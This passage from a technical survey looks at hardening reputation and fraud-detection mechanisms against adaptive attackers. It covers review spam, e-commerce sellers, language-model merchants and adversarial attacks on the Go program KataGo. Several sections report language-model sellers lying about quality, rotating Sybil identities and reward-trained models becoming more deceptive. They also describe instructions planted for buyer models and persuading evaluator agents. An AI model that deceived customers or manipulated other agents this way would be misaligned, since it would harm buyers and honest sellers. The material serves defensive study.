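For the final test, Dou and colleagues fixed the learned weights and gave the spammer new accounts but the same target businesses. In Chicago and New York, the learned blend did better on average than any single detector or an equal blend. On the largest dataset, YelpZip, Fraudar alone did better. They explain that the new accounts there included more with over 100 reviews, and such accounts form the dense clusters that Fraudar looks for. Even a perfect detector could not have removed all the fakes from that dataset, since the spammer posted 9,000 and the detector could remove only 1% of all reviews, or about 6,000.

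The spammer in this test chose among five attacks with equal probability and didn't respond to the finished detector, so the test shows how well the blend works with unfamiliar accounts but doesn't measure exploitability. An easy first step would have been to run each attack alone against the final weights and report the worst result. The damage measure also includes no penalty for deleting an honest review. Dou and colleagues assume that human inspectors catch these mistakes, but the site in the experiment just deletes the top 1%.

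### A shop that decides which sellers to show

*Reinforcement Mechanism Design for Fraudulent Behaviour in E-Commerce* (Cai, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2018) changes what a good reputation earns instead of trying to detect fake sales. Large shopping sites show buyers the sellers with strong sales records, so sellers fake sales to get shown. In this study, the platform controls how many impressions (appearances on a buyer's screen) each seller gets per day. It sees total sales, real and fake combined, and aims to maximise revenue from the real ones.

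Cai and colleagues modelled sellers' behaviour using three months of records for 50,000 sellers on a large Chinese site, including sales linked to buyers whom the site had penalised. They trained a neural network to predict from 64 days of a seller's history how many sales he would fake next. On a sample with equal numbers of fakers and non-fakers, it identified the fakers with 82% accuracy. Simulated sellers adapt only through this network. When a new rule changes a seller's impressions and sales, his history changes, and so does the number of fake sales the network predicts.

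They first tried simple rules over 20 simulated days. A greedy rule, which favours sellers with the most recorded sales per impression, brought in the most real revenue, although fake sales directly raise that ratio. Splitting impressions evenly among all sellers led to the least faking. Two rules from earlier work reduced faking but didn't eliminate it. Those rules would make honesty the best policy for perfectly rational sellers if the designer knew the sellers' costs.

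Cai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to find a rule for 500 sellers. In a test over 10,000 simulated days, it produced far more real revenue than the simple rules or the platform's own rule, which they had to reconstruct with another neural network. They report fake revenue for the simple rules but not for the learned one. The learning program was rewarded only for real revenue, so its training discouraged faking only where it reduced real sales.

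The simulated sellers also never look for a more profitable way to cheat. They repeat patterns from three months under the old rules for the equivalent of 27 years. A learned rule that differs greatly from the old ones may therefore seem successful partly because the model predicts sellers' behavior poorly. To address this, Cai and colleagues propose a "repeated evolution" in which the platform introduces the new rule, collects fresh data, refits the model of the sellers and learns another rule. The rules would then co-evolve with real attackers. They report no results for this process, so the experiment covers only one round of adaptation by the platform and none by the sellers.

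### When honest users have to learn too

Both studies treat honest users as a fixed part of the environment. On a real site, honest users also have to learn what the scores mean each time the mechanism changes. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave ten learning agents a rule that ranks highly in earlier theory. Under this rule, an agent gets a good reputation by helping those in good standing and refusing to help the rest. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by more than 1.

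When help was worth 5, theory predicted about 70% cooperation, but the agents cooperated hardly more than under a useless rule. Even when it was worth 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Most agents learned to ignore reputations and help no one, because that is also an equilibrium and is easier to find for agents that are just starting to learn. Anastassacos and colleagues got the agents to cooperate by adding some with fixed good behaviour and rewarding the others for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves. This worked even when the agents had to learn how to assign reputations and how to use them at the same time.

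In that last case, a reputation rule and behaviour come close to co-evolving, but nobody is trying to attack the rule. The case suggests that a designer who changes the mechanism every round should check whether honest users can keep up. Without that check, a mechanism can look excellent against attackers in a simulation that assumes honest users already understand it.

### Rules rewritten by language models

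Dou and colleagues could only reweight existing detectors, whereas a language model can write new rules. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites rules for placing shared facilities, and a program scores each rule on a set of problem instances and keeps the best. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of language-model agents vote on changes to their own rules, for comparison with rules that a language model evolved beforehand. Other experiments keep the rules fixed and adapt the attacker. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) does this with six successive versions of a language-model troll.

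Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, use a language model to rewrite the written rules, called a constitution, that each of two opposing teams follows. Three cooperators and three free-riders, all language-model agents, play a game in which they can pay into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, and players can also pay to punish each other. The language model improves one team's constitution against the other's current one, then switches teams, for 30 generations.

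The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78, and both stayed there for the last ten generations. Kumar and colleagues call this a near-parity equilibrium, but the maximum possible score in this game is 0.8, so both teams finished close to it. The scoring formula adds points for using the pot and deducts points for free-riding within the team, so the free-riders, who were meant to act as attackers, improved their score largely by giving up free-riding. When they were scored only on how badly the cooperators did, they held the cooperators to an average of 0.20.

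The same problem appeared in a second game, in which two teams gather resources on a grid and can attack or rob each other. When each team was scored on its own results, the attackers learned to build their own projects, and the two teams' scores were almost unrelated. Kumar and colleagues fixed this by scoring each team on its lead over the other. They also found that noisy scores could ruin the search. When they scored each attacking constitution on two simulated games, the attackers drifted away from attacking, but with five games they remained strong for all 30 generations.

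A designer of a reputation mechanism could make the same mistake by rewarding simulated attackers for total profit in a market where honest selling pays well. The attackers would become honest sellers, and the drop in fraud would make the mechanism look successful. Rewarding them only for profit beyond what an honest seller would make would avoid this.

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that constitutions evolved against attackers are more robust than others, because they haven't tested these constitutions against new opponents. Their language model changes how the players behave but not the rules of the game, such as what a player gives up to punish another. The equivalent in a reputation market would be changing how buyers and sellers behave without changing the score formula.

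None of these experiments runs the full loop on a reputation mechanism, with a program rewriting the scoring rule and attackers searching for new ways to exploit each version. A published example may exist, but these are the closest ones found. One possible obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating games as the part of PSRO that takes the most computation, but for a reputation mechanism, searching for attacks may take more. If each estimate used as many simulated games as Staab and Engel's did, a payoff table for 20 mechanisms and 20 attacks would take about 210 million rounds. Their genetic algorithm uses that many in just over three generations, and the loop needs a complete new search every time the mechanism changes.

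## Language-model agents as attackers

Most of the attackers so far choose from actions that a programmer listed in advance, such as posting a false report or failing to deliver. A language model can also write the text around those actions, including product listings, reviews and messages to buyers. Reputation formulas usually don't use this text, but buyers read it, and some of them may be language models shopping for someone.

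Fake reviewing already looks common among AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a live reputation system for agents on three blockchains and flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers as probable Sybil accounts because they shared funding sources.

### What a language model adds

Fifty accounts that post the same praise are easy to link. A language model can easily write fifty different versions, so a site can no longer rely on repeated wording to link the accounts. Rewording does not help an attacker against a mechanism that ignores text, such as the one built from payment records in *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

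A seller can also put false evidence where a reputation formula doesn't count it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an open-source simulated market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or contractors. They tested a fixed list of manipulations, including invented awards, instructions aimed at the buyer's model, and made-up customer reviews inside a restaurant's own description. The buyer's model would read those reviews even though a formula that counts ratings would not include them.

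A tester can describe the market to a language-model attacker in plain language and let it choose the strategy. Agents in Magentic Marketplace can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. They query the server for the list of available actions, so a tester could add ratings or refunds without rewriting every agent, although each new action would still have to be programmed.

A tester who adds ratings to such a market should first check that the ratings affect who gets the sale, because a seller who can win by answering quickly has little reason to attack them. Bansal and colleagues found that all their models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better ones.

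The feedback may also come from a language model. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes a payment system in which an "evaluator agent" decides whether the seller delivered what it promised. It warns that this agent is a new target. An attacker who persuades the agent to approve bad work gets paid, and if the system also records the verdict as feedback, he gets a good reputation too.

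### How the attacker improves between rounds

The cheapest way to make a language-model agent adapt is to give it a memory. After each round, a program adds the seller's sales, profit and ratings to the text that the model reads before its next decision. The model doesn't change, so deleting the record erases everything it has learned.

The model can also rewrite its strategy based on how the last version performed, as in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Hennes and colleagues. The strategy may be a short note to itself, a set of rules or a program.

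Training goes further and changes the model's weights, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned more. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models for success in simulated sales, elections and social media. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. Rewarding sales could therefore produce a dishonest seller even if the designer did not intend to build one.

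Three studies from 2026 put language-model sellers into markets with reputations. None of them trained its attackers.

### Sellers who could lie about quality

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. All twenty were copies of GPT-4o with a memory of earlier rounds. A good item cost 4 dollars to make and sold for 8, and a poor one cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller could advertise a poor item as good and earn 6 dollars instead of the 4 from selling a good item honestly. Buyers learned an item's quality after paying and gave a thumbs up or down. Lei and colleagues told the sellers to maximise profit but did not tell them to cheat, and ran each condition five times.

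They asked every seller in every round about five weaknesses taken from Kerr and Cohen's work. Each question described an opportunity and offered two answers, one of which exploited it. The percentages below are averages over the five runs.

| Opportunity | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheat in the last round | 100% |
| Drop a bad record by taking a new identity | 63% |
| Sell poor goods before buyers know the seller | 43% |
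| Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16% |

These are answers to hypothetical questions. The question about new identities, for instance, asked every seller to assume that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, even if it had been honest. The sellers' actions are better evidence. In an average run, they listed about 132 poor items as good ones, or 26% of their listings, and took a new identity about 11 times. They cheated without instructions to do so, but they didn't invent the change of identity, which was one of only two functions they could call.

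The ratings also had no effect on sales. Buyers bought every item on offer in every condition, so neither a bad record nor a new identity changed how much a seller sold. The experiment therefore measures how often GPT-4o cheats when bad ratings don't reduce its sales, not how well ratings hold up against cheating. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that ratings matter financially only when buyers can't afford everything, and plan to test that case.

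By this standard the attackers were weak. A seller had 18 dollars to spend on production in each round, enough for nine poor items. If it sold them all as good, it would make 54 dollars. Four good items sold honestly would make 16. The actual average was about 12. (If all ten sellers cheated as much as possible, the buyers would run out of money, but the average would still be about 38.)

#### Backing a claim with a deposit

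Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, which they call a warrant. The deposit for a claim of good quality is 8 dollars. A buyer can pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim, and if it was false, the seller forfeits the deposit and loses 2 dollars on the sale overall. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability $p$, a seller who backs one earns $6-8p$ dollars on average. This is less than the 4 dollars from an honest sale whenever $p$ is above 1/4.

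The table gives the average number of poor items per run that sellers sold as good. For the last three rows, Lei and colleagues added a message about financial pressure to a channel that sellers could read.

| Condition | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

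Without pressure, deposits also raised total seller profit from 1,234 to 1,625 dollars and nearly doubled the buyers' gains. They made little difference to cheating in the price war, but that result is very uncertain because it comes from only five runs, with an average of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 7.8.

The deposits were optional, so they shouldn't have stopped a profit-maximising seller. Lei and colleagues note that such a seller would lie without posting a deposit and keep the full 6 dollars, since buyers also bought goods sold without one. Cheating fell because GPT-4o mostly failed to use this loophole. A better attacker would probably find it, and closing it would require buyers who refuse claims of good quality made without a deposit.

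The sellers adapted through their memory, but the rules for ratings and deposits stayed fixed within each condition. Lei and colleagues didn't test either version against a new kind of attacker.

### One seller behind many accounts

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve seller accounts and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Across runs, one dishonest seller controlled none, three, six or nine of the seller accounts. It advertised poor cars as better ones and wrote its listings in five styles, such as formal, technical or brief, so that they looked unrelated.

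An account's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten, and new accounts started at 0.8. When one of the dishonest seller's accounts fell below 0.3, the program replaced it with a new one. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the listings. Karten and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers, with 24 runs for each.

The buyers resisted fraud fairly well. Dishonest accounts received less than 5% of revenue when they made up three of the twelve accounts, and 10% to 17% when they made up nine. As their number rose from three to nine, buyers also declined more offers, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Karten and colleagues also ran markets with the ratings hidden, but they report these results only for markets where buyers could see them. Comparing the two would have shown how much of the protection came from the reputation mechanism and how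 much from buyers recognising suspicious listings.

The attacker was also easier to spot than it needed to be. Its accounts ended with reputations of 0.4 to 0.5, while honest sellers had nearly perfect ones. New accounts were free and started at 0.8, so it could have hidden much of this gap by replacing accounts sooner. Even a crude search could have tuned the single number that determines when to replace an account.

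#### Training a buyer to resist

Karten and colleagues first gave buyers extra instructions to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to check it against the seller's reputation. With six dishonest accounts and Gemini buyers, this cut the share of revenue going to fraud by about 30%.

They then used reinforcement learning to train one buyer, a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The reward combined detection of dishonest accounts (40%), the buyer's own gains (30%) and the health of the market (30%). Training had seven stages of 16 simulated markets each, and the number of dishonest accounts rose from three to about seven as detection improved.

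The detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and the rate of purchases from dishonest accounts ended at 11%. The gain is small, and Karten and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show whether it exceeds ordinary variation. But the market had become harder by the end, so the four-point gain may understate what the buyer learned. The buyer's rate of buying from honest sellers, which also matters to a designer, ranged from 17% to 33%.

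Only the defender adapted in this study. The dishonest seller kept the same replacement rule throughout training, and only its number of accounts changed. The reputation formula also stayed fixed. Karten and colleagues say they haven't tested the trained buyer in markets where the other agents keep adapting.

### A penalty based on complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied merchants who add false claims to their listings, for example that a product is waterproof. The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Each merchant has a reputation $r$ between 0 and 1, which changes every round:

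$$r\leftarrow r+\rho(1-r)-P,\qquad P=c(1+\lambda r)\max(0,D-\tau)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate at which a reputation recovers by itself, $D$ is the complaint rate and $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty $P$. The other two settings deal with specific weaknesses of a flat penalty:

- **The forgiven rate $\tau$** protects honest merchants. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake in the main experiment, so $\tau$ is 0.075 and complaints up to that rate cost nothing.
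- **The slope $\lambda$** makes the same excess of complaints cost a trusted merchant more. Yang and colleagues assume that misled buyers complain less often about sellers with good reputations. They set $\lambda$ to about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

A platform could estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. An attacker who floods the market with accounts that draw many complaints might push the estimate up and get more lies forgiven. The drop in complaints about trusted sellers is harder to estimate, because the platform doesn't know which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues treat the drop as an assumption and suggest that audits could supply the data.

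They tested the penalty with Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Thirty merchants sold products from real brand catalogues over five or six rounds, and each experiment used thirty different draws of the market. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the new penalty, compared with 96% under the beta system and 91% under a strong flat penalty.

#### How the merchants responded

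The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They cut their false claims only when Yang and colleagues also inserted a short note after a fall in reputation. The note, which didn't mention honesty, stated that reputation and sales had dropped after the merchant's last change and advised reversing it.

To separate the effect of the note from the effect of the penalty, Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

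- Merchants with no penalty and no note.
- Merchants with no penalty and a neutral note about reviewing their work.
- Merchants with the penalty and the neutral note.
- Merchants with the penalty and the note about lost reputation and sales.

The false share of added claims was about the same in the first three groups. In the last group, when the note stayed in memory, the false share was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in the second group for the two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. Without memory, merchants went back to lying when their reputations recovered.

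A general warning in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales had much less effect than the note. The false share stayed near 50% with the warning, compared with 6% to 31% with the note.

On a real site, a merchant's owner decides what text its model receives, and a dishonest owner would leave the note out. The penalty would still reduce that merchant's sales, but it would probably not make its listings more honest. Yang and colleagues found that their penalty protected consumers and honest merchants better overall than the alternatives, but the merchants in that comparison also had the note, so the ranking might be different without it.

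#### A merchant that tries to stay under the limit

A merchant could also lie just enough to avoid the penalty. Suppose misled buyers complain with probability $p_d$ and satisfied ones with probability $p_f$. If a share $f$ of the merchant's added claims is false and its listings reach all their potential buyers, its complaint rate is $p_d f+p_f(1-f)$. The platform forgives a rate of $(1+m)p_f$, where $m$ is the safety margin. Setting the two equal gives the largest share of lies that costs nothing:

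$$f=\frac{m\,p_f}{p_d-p_f}$$

With a margin of 0.5, mistaken complaints at 5% and a 30% chance that a misled buyer complains, this is 10%.

Yang and colleagues told language-model merchants that such a limit existed, without giving its value, and instructed them to stay just below it. The merchants overshot it badly, with 47% to 77% of their added claims being false, and misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The calculated strategy would have misled only 2.3% in the same setting. An attacker that overshoots the limit can therefore do more damage than one that follows the calculated strategy, although it also loses its reputation.

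The 2.3% applies to a merchant who avoids every penalty, so it isn't an upper bound on what a competent liar could do. He might earn more by accepting some loss of reputation, or by lying freely and then opening a new account, which this market didn't allow.

The merchants adapted through notes and memory, while the penalty rule stayed fixed. Yang and colleagues set the rule's values from the assumed complaint rates rather than from the merchants' behaviour, so the merchants told about the limit were new opponents in a narrow sense. But they had only a few rounds to find the limit and were not trained against the finished rule.

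### Unwilling to cheat or bad at it

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a weak mechanism can look strong if a simulated attacker declines to cheat. None of the three studies reports how often its models refused outright, but the profits in Lei and colleagues' market suggest that the sellers also lacked skill. A competent seller that refused to lie would have made 16 dollars a round, while the average seller made 12 despite some cheating. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may be better at both honest trade and fraud.

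In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play expert sellers, like doctors or mechanics, who know what a customer needs and can sell the wrong treatment or overcharge. With no particular goal in their instructions, the sellers tried to defraud customers whenever the rules allowed it. Erlei and Meub called the two sides only "Player A" and "Player B", which may have made it harder for the model to recognise the fraud. When they gave the sellers a goal of fairness or overall efficiency, dishonesty almost disappeared in one-off encounters. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects.

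The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the market's rules. Yang and colleagues tried six ways of asking merchants to be honest while urging them to beat their rivals, and the share of false claims ranged from 43% to 93% across wordings and models. With a second set of instructions, which stressed matching rivals' claims, the share ranged from 52% to 83%. Those instructions also told merchants to ignore generic disclaimers, which may have weakened the request for honesty.

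Lei and colleagues' results show a similar sensitivity. Sellers under financial pressure cheated much less than sellers without it, the opposite of what one would expect. But the runs with pressure also let sellers message each other, which may have mattered more than the pressure. A tester who tries only one wording can't tell whether low fraud is due to the mechanism or to the prompt.

### Many copies of the same attacker

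Sellers that run on the same model are not independent attackers. In Lei and colleagues' market, every seller in every run gave the same answer about cheating in the last round. Erlei and Meub found that fraud was more polarised in their markets than in experiments with people. Adding copies of a model makes the averages more precise but may reveal no new attacks.

Different models can behave very differently under the same rules. In another part of *Agent Bazaar*, five firms competed on price. On average, 87% of the firms went bankrupt when run by Gemini 3 Flash, 67% when run by GPT 5.4, and none when run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester would probably learn more from a few runs with each of several models than from many runs with one. Testers can also get variety by keeping an archive of deliberately different attacks.

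### What a run costs

Language-model attackers are slower and more expensive than scripts. One run of Lei and colleagues' market needs about 300 model decisions, even without the questions about strategy. Lei and colleagues explain that studies of this kind usually have few runs because of the cost.

Karten and colleagues' price-competition experiment gives a rough idea of the difference in time. Their training took about 24 hours on an H200, a data-centre processor, and covered 864 simulated markets, each with five firms and 32 rounds. That is about 138,000 decisions, or 1.6 per second. At this rate, the 67 million rounds in one generation of Staab and Engel's genetic algorithm would take about 16 months, even with only one decision per round. The estimate includes training time, and more processors would shorten it, but the model is fairly small and a larger one would probably take longer.

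A language model may need far fewer trials, because it has already learned something about how people cheat. It is less suited to finding exact values, as the merchants who overshot the complaint limit showed. It would make sense to have the model propose attacks and write them as short programs, then use a search that needs little compute to tune the numbers. For the dishonest car seller, the model could suggest replacing accounts before their reputations look bad, and the search could try every replacement point from 0.3 to 0.8.

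## Overfitting to the attackers met in training

A designer who hardens a mechanism by co-evolution usually stops when it resists the attackers from the latest rounds. Good results against those attackers are almost guaranteed by then, so they show little about how the mechanism would do against others. Machine-learning researchers deal with the same problem by testing a model on examples they held back from training. The equivalent here is an attacker that the tester trains from scratch against the finished mechanism and never uses to harden it.

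### The overfitting gap

Let $L(m,a)$ be the owner's loss when mechanism $m$ faces attack $a$. Let $T$ be the set of attacks the designer used for hardening, and let $F_B$ be the attacks that fresh searches find against the finished mechanism, each with a search budget of $B$. The overfitting gap is

$$G_B(m)=\max_{a\in F_B}L(m,a)-\max_{a\in T}L(m,a)$$

The test attackers should have the same search budget as the training attackers. A much larger search would find more damaging attacks on almost any mechanism, so it could produce a gap between training and test results even without overfitting.

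Suppose a site loses 50 a day to a fresh attacker before hardening. Afterwards it loses at most 5 to the training attackers and 30 to fresh ones. The gap is 25, and an owner who saw only the training result would expect a sixth of the true loss. The hardening still helped, because it cut the loss to fresh attackers from 50 to 30. The gap measures how misleading the training result is, not how good the mechanism is, since a site that loses 50 a day to every attacker has a gap of zero.

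Equal budgets are hard to arrange when each attacker starts from the previous one. The attacker in round ten has benefited from ten searches, so a fresh attacker with one round's budget may do worse, which would make the gap negative. A tester should state whether the budget covers one round or the whole sequence of attackers.

### Three checks and three attacks

The gap can be as large as possible even when every step of the hardening was correct. Suppose a site can run one of three checks each day, and each check stops one attack and misses the other two. An attack that gets through does 1 unit of damage.

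| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As with the single inspector earlier, alternating best responses never settle. The attacker answers check 1 with attack 2, check 2 with attack 3 and check 3 with attack 1, so the site returns to check 1. Whenever the designer stops, the current check blocks the latest attack completely but still has a worst-case damage of 1, so the gap measured against that attack is 1.

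Now suppose the site picks one of the three checks each day with equal probability, and the attacker can't see which. Every attack gets through two times in three, so the worst-case average damage is 2/3. No other mixture does better. If the site runs check $k$ with probability $q_k$, attack $k$ does an average damage of $1-q_k$. At least one of the three probabilities must be 1/3 or less, so at least one attack does an average damage of 2/3 or more.

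The random choice has a gap of zero because old and new attacks do equal damage. However, it loses 2/3 to the latest attack, while the right check loses nothing. A designer who compared the two by their gaps would reject the better mechanism.

Keeping all three attacks in a hall of fame, an idea Rosin and Belew introduced in the 1990s, would reveal the weakness but not remove it, because each check used alone loses 1 to at least one of the attacks. The designer also has to allow mixtures of checks, as double oracle does.

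### How hardening goes wrong

The endless switching in this example is called cycling. It can happen whenever strategies beat each other in a circle, which Watson and Pollack call intransitive superiority in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). They illustrate it with simple number games and distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an outside measure.

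A small number game shows the difference. Each player has two numbers. To decide a match, find the position where the two players' numbers are closer, and the player with the higher number there wins. (1, 6) beats (4, 5) because their second numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. Similarly, (2, 4) beats (1, 6), and (4, 5) beats (2, 4). A search that always replaces the current player with one that beats it can therefore go from (4, 5) to (1, 6) to (2, 4) and back to (4, 5). Each new player beats the one it replaces, but the sum of the player's numbers falls from 9 to 7 to 6 before returning to 9.

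Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between progress against current, past and new opponents. They wrote that previous experiments had shown no long-term progress against new opponents, and that the most common outcome was a cycle in which similar strategies disappeared and came back.

A mechanism can also lose its defence against an old attack when training isn't going in cycles. Once an attack disappears from training, keeping the defence against it earns no reward. Defences that burden honest users are even more likely to be lost. If a site holds back new sellers' money for two weeks and attackers give up on new accounts, the hold stops nobody in the simulation but still annoys honest sellers, so the next update will probably remove it.

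*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) reports forgetting in a board game where one side tries to capture a king and the other tries to help it escape. As training went on, the program did worse against its own earlier versions. The remedies were to keep training data for 16 rounds instead of 8, add rotated copies of the boards, and play a quarter of the games against randomly chosen past versions.

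Disengagement happens when one side wins so easily that neither gets a useful signal. If an attack does the same damage to every candidate mechanism, the designer's program can't determine which candidate is closer to stopping it. Dou and colleagues' five detectors came close to this, because their worst cases were nearly identical. Disengagement is easy to mistake for success because the scores stop changing.

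The fourth failure is narrow specialisation, in which the mechanism fits details of past attacks that a new attacker can easily change. Kerr and Cohen's reputation-lag attacker, for example, trades honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15 and leaves. Suppose a site can hold all of a new seller's income for a probation period and refund the buyers if he cheats. Long holds are hard on honest sellers, so a program that tunes this single setting against the reputation-lag attacker will overfit by choosing the shortest period that leaves him with nothing, about 61 days. A new attacker can then wait until day 62, when the site pays him immediately, to start cheating.

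#### Attacks that work only in the simulator

A search can also exploit mistakes in the simulation. In Kerr and Cohen's market, buyers discover a fraud exactly 14 days after paying. A learned attacker could come to depend on that delay, cheating everyone for 13 days and changing accounts on the 14th. On a real site, some buyers complain after a week and others after a month, so this timing would be wrong.

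The designer can make the same mistake. A rule that releases payments on day 15 stops all fraud in the simulator, but on a real site late complaints arrive after the seller has been paid. Fresh attackers won't reveal this problem if they train in the same simulator. The tester has to change the simulator too, for example by drawing the complaint delay from a range the designer never used during hardening.

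### Retrained attackers in Go

The best measurements of overfitting to attackers come from the board game Go. An attacking program can beat KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then capturing the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack (named after the ring, and unrelated to cycling in training) won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that it loses to amateurs, who can easily learn to stop the attack.

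KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the retrained program became immune to the original attacker. But after the attacker trained further against retrained versions of KataGo, it won 47% of games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs against newly trained attackers. The first, from the developer of the program KataGo, starts a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions related to known attacks. The second was nine rounds of co-evolution, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program trained with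 a transformer, a type of neural network that may handle patterns across the whole board better than KataGo's usual type.

The table gives each attacker's win rate. More search makes the defender stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman when searching 64 positions per move. The last column gives the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attackers it was built on, as a share of the compute used to train the defender.

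| Defender | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker wins | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Next attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
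| After nine rounds | Next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Nearly fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Nearly fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones when the rules forbid it to take one back. Nearly all the other attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size or in the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and defend against every version in the same way, but KataGo's defence against one version didn't reliably work against the next.

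#### How large the gap was

After nine rounds, the hardened program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The nearly fresh attacker beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, so the gap was close to 80 percentage points. (This attacker wasn't entirely fresh. It started from an early copy of the original attacker, made before that program had discovered the ring, and then found a version of the ring by itself.)

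Tseng and colleagues measure computing in days on one graphics processor, and their totals imply that the attacker used about 570 such days in an average round of the series. The nearly fresh attacker needed 500 to win more than 60% of games at 256 positions per move. It did so sooner than the original attacker had beaten the unhardened program, so at this level of search the hardening doesn't seem to have slowed a new attacker.

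At 4,096 positions, however, the nearly fresh attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate, while the next attacker in the series won 59%. A tester who used only fresh attackers would have called the program almost safe at this level. It makes sense to test with both an attacker that starts over and one that builds on everything earlier attackers learned.

The share of computing in the table understates how much the attacks needed relative to the hardening, because most of the defender's training went into learning ordinary Go. The hardening itself, including the computing used for the original attacker, took about 6,600 processor-days, compared with 1,401 for the nearly fresh attacker. The attacker's advantage in computing was therefore closer to five to one than twenty to one. Hardening also weakened the program against its earlier version. The program from before the nine rounds beat the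 hardened one in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 positions.

#### Which failure it was

Tseng and colleagues also played every version of the defender against every version of the attacker. Defenders that searched at least 16 positions usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. They kept training data from every round, which probably explains why they didn't forget. The results don't fit cycling or forgetting, so narrow specialisation is the remaining explanation.

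Three of the defenders seemed more robust than the others because the attackers trained against them did badly, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the three defenders were no better than the rest.

#### Later work

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined transformer layers with KataGo's usual layers. On 24 games in which the original attacker had used the ring, the combined network cut the attack's success from 70% to 24%. This tested old attacks, and KataGo had passed similar tests before new attackers beat it. In April 2026 the KataGo project added a large new network that it describes as very strong. The win rates above don't apply to that network, and its strength in ordinary games doesn't show how robust it is.

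### Programs that fight a growing list of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. (These are not the Kumar and colleagues who studied constitutions.) A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and revises the programs, and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that survive longest.

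They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. On average, however, each evolved program beat or tied only 28% of the human programs. Reporting only the collective result would have hidden how specialised each evolved program was.

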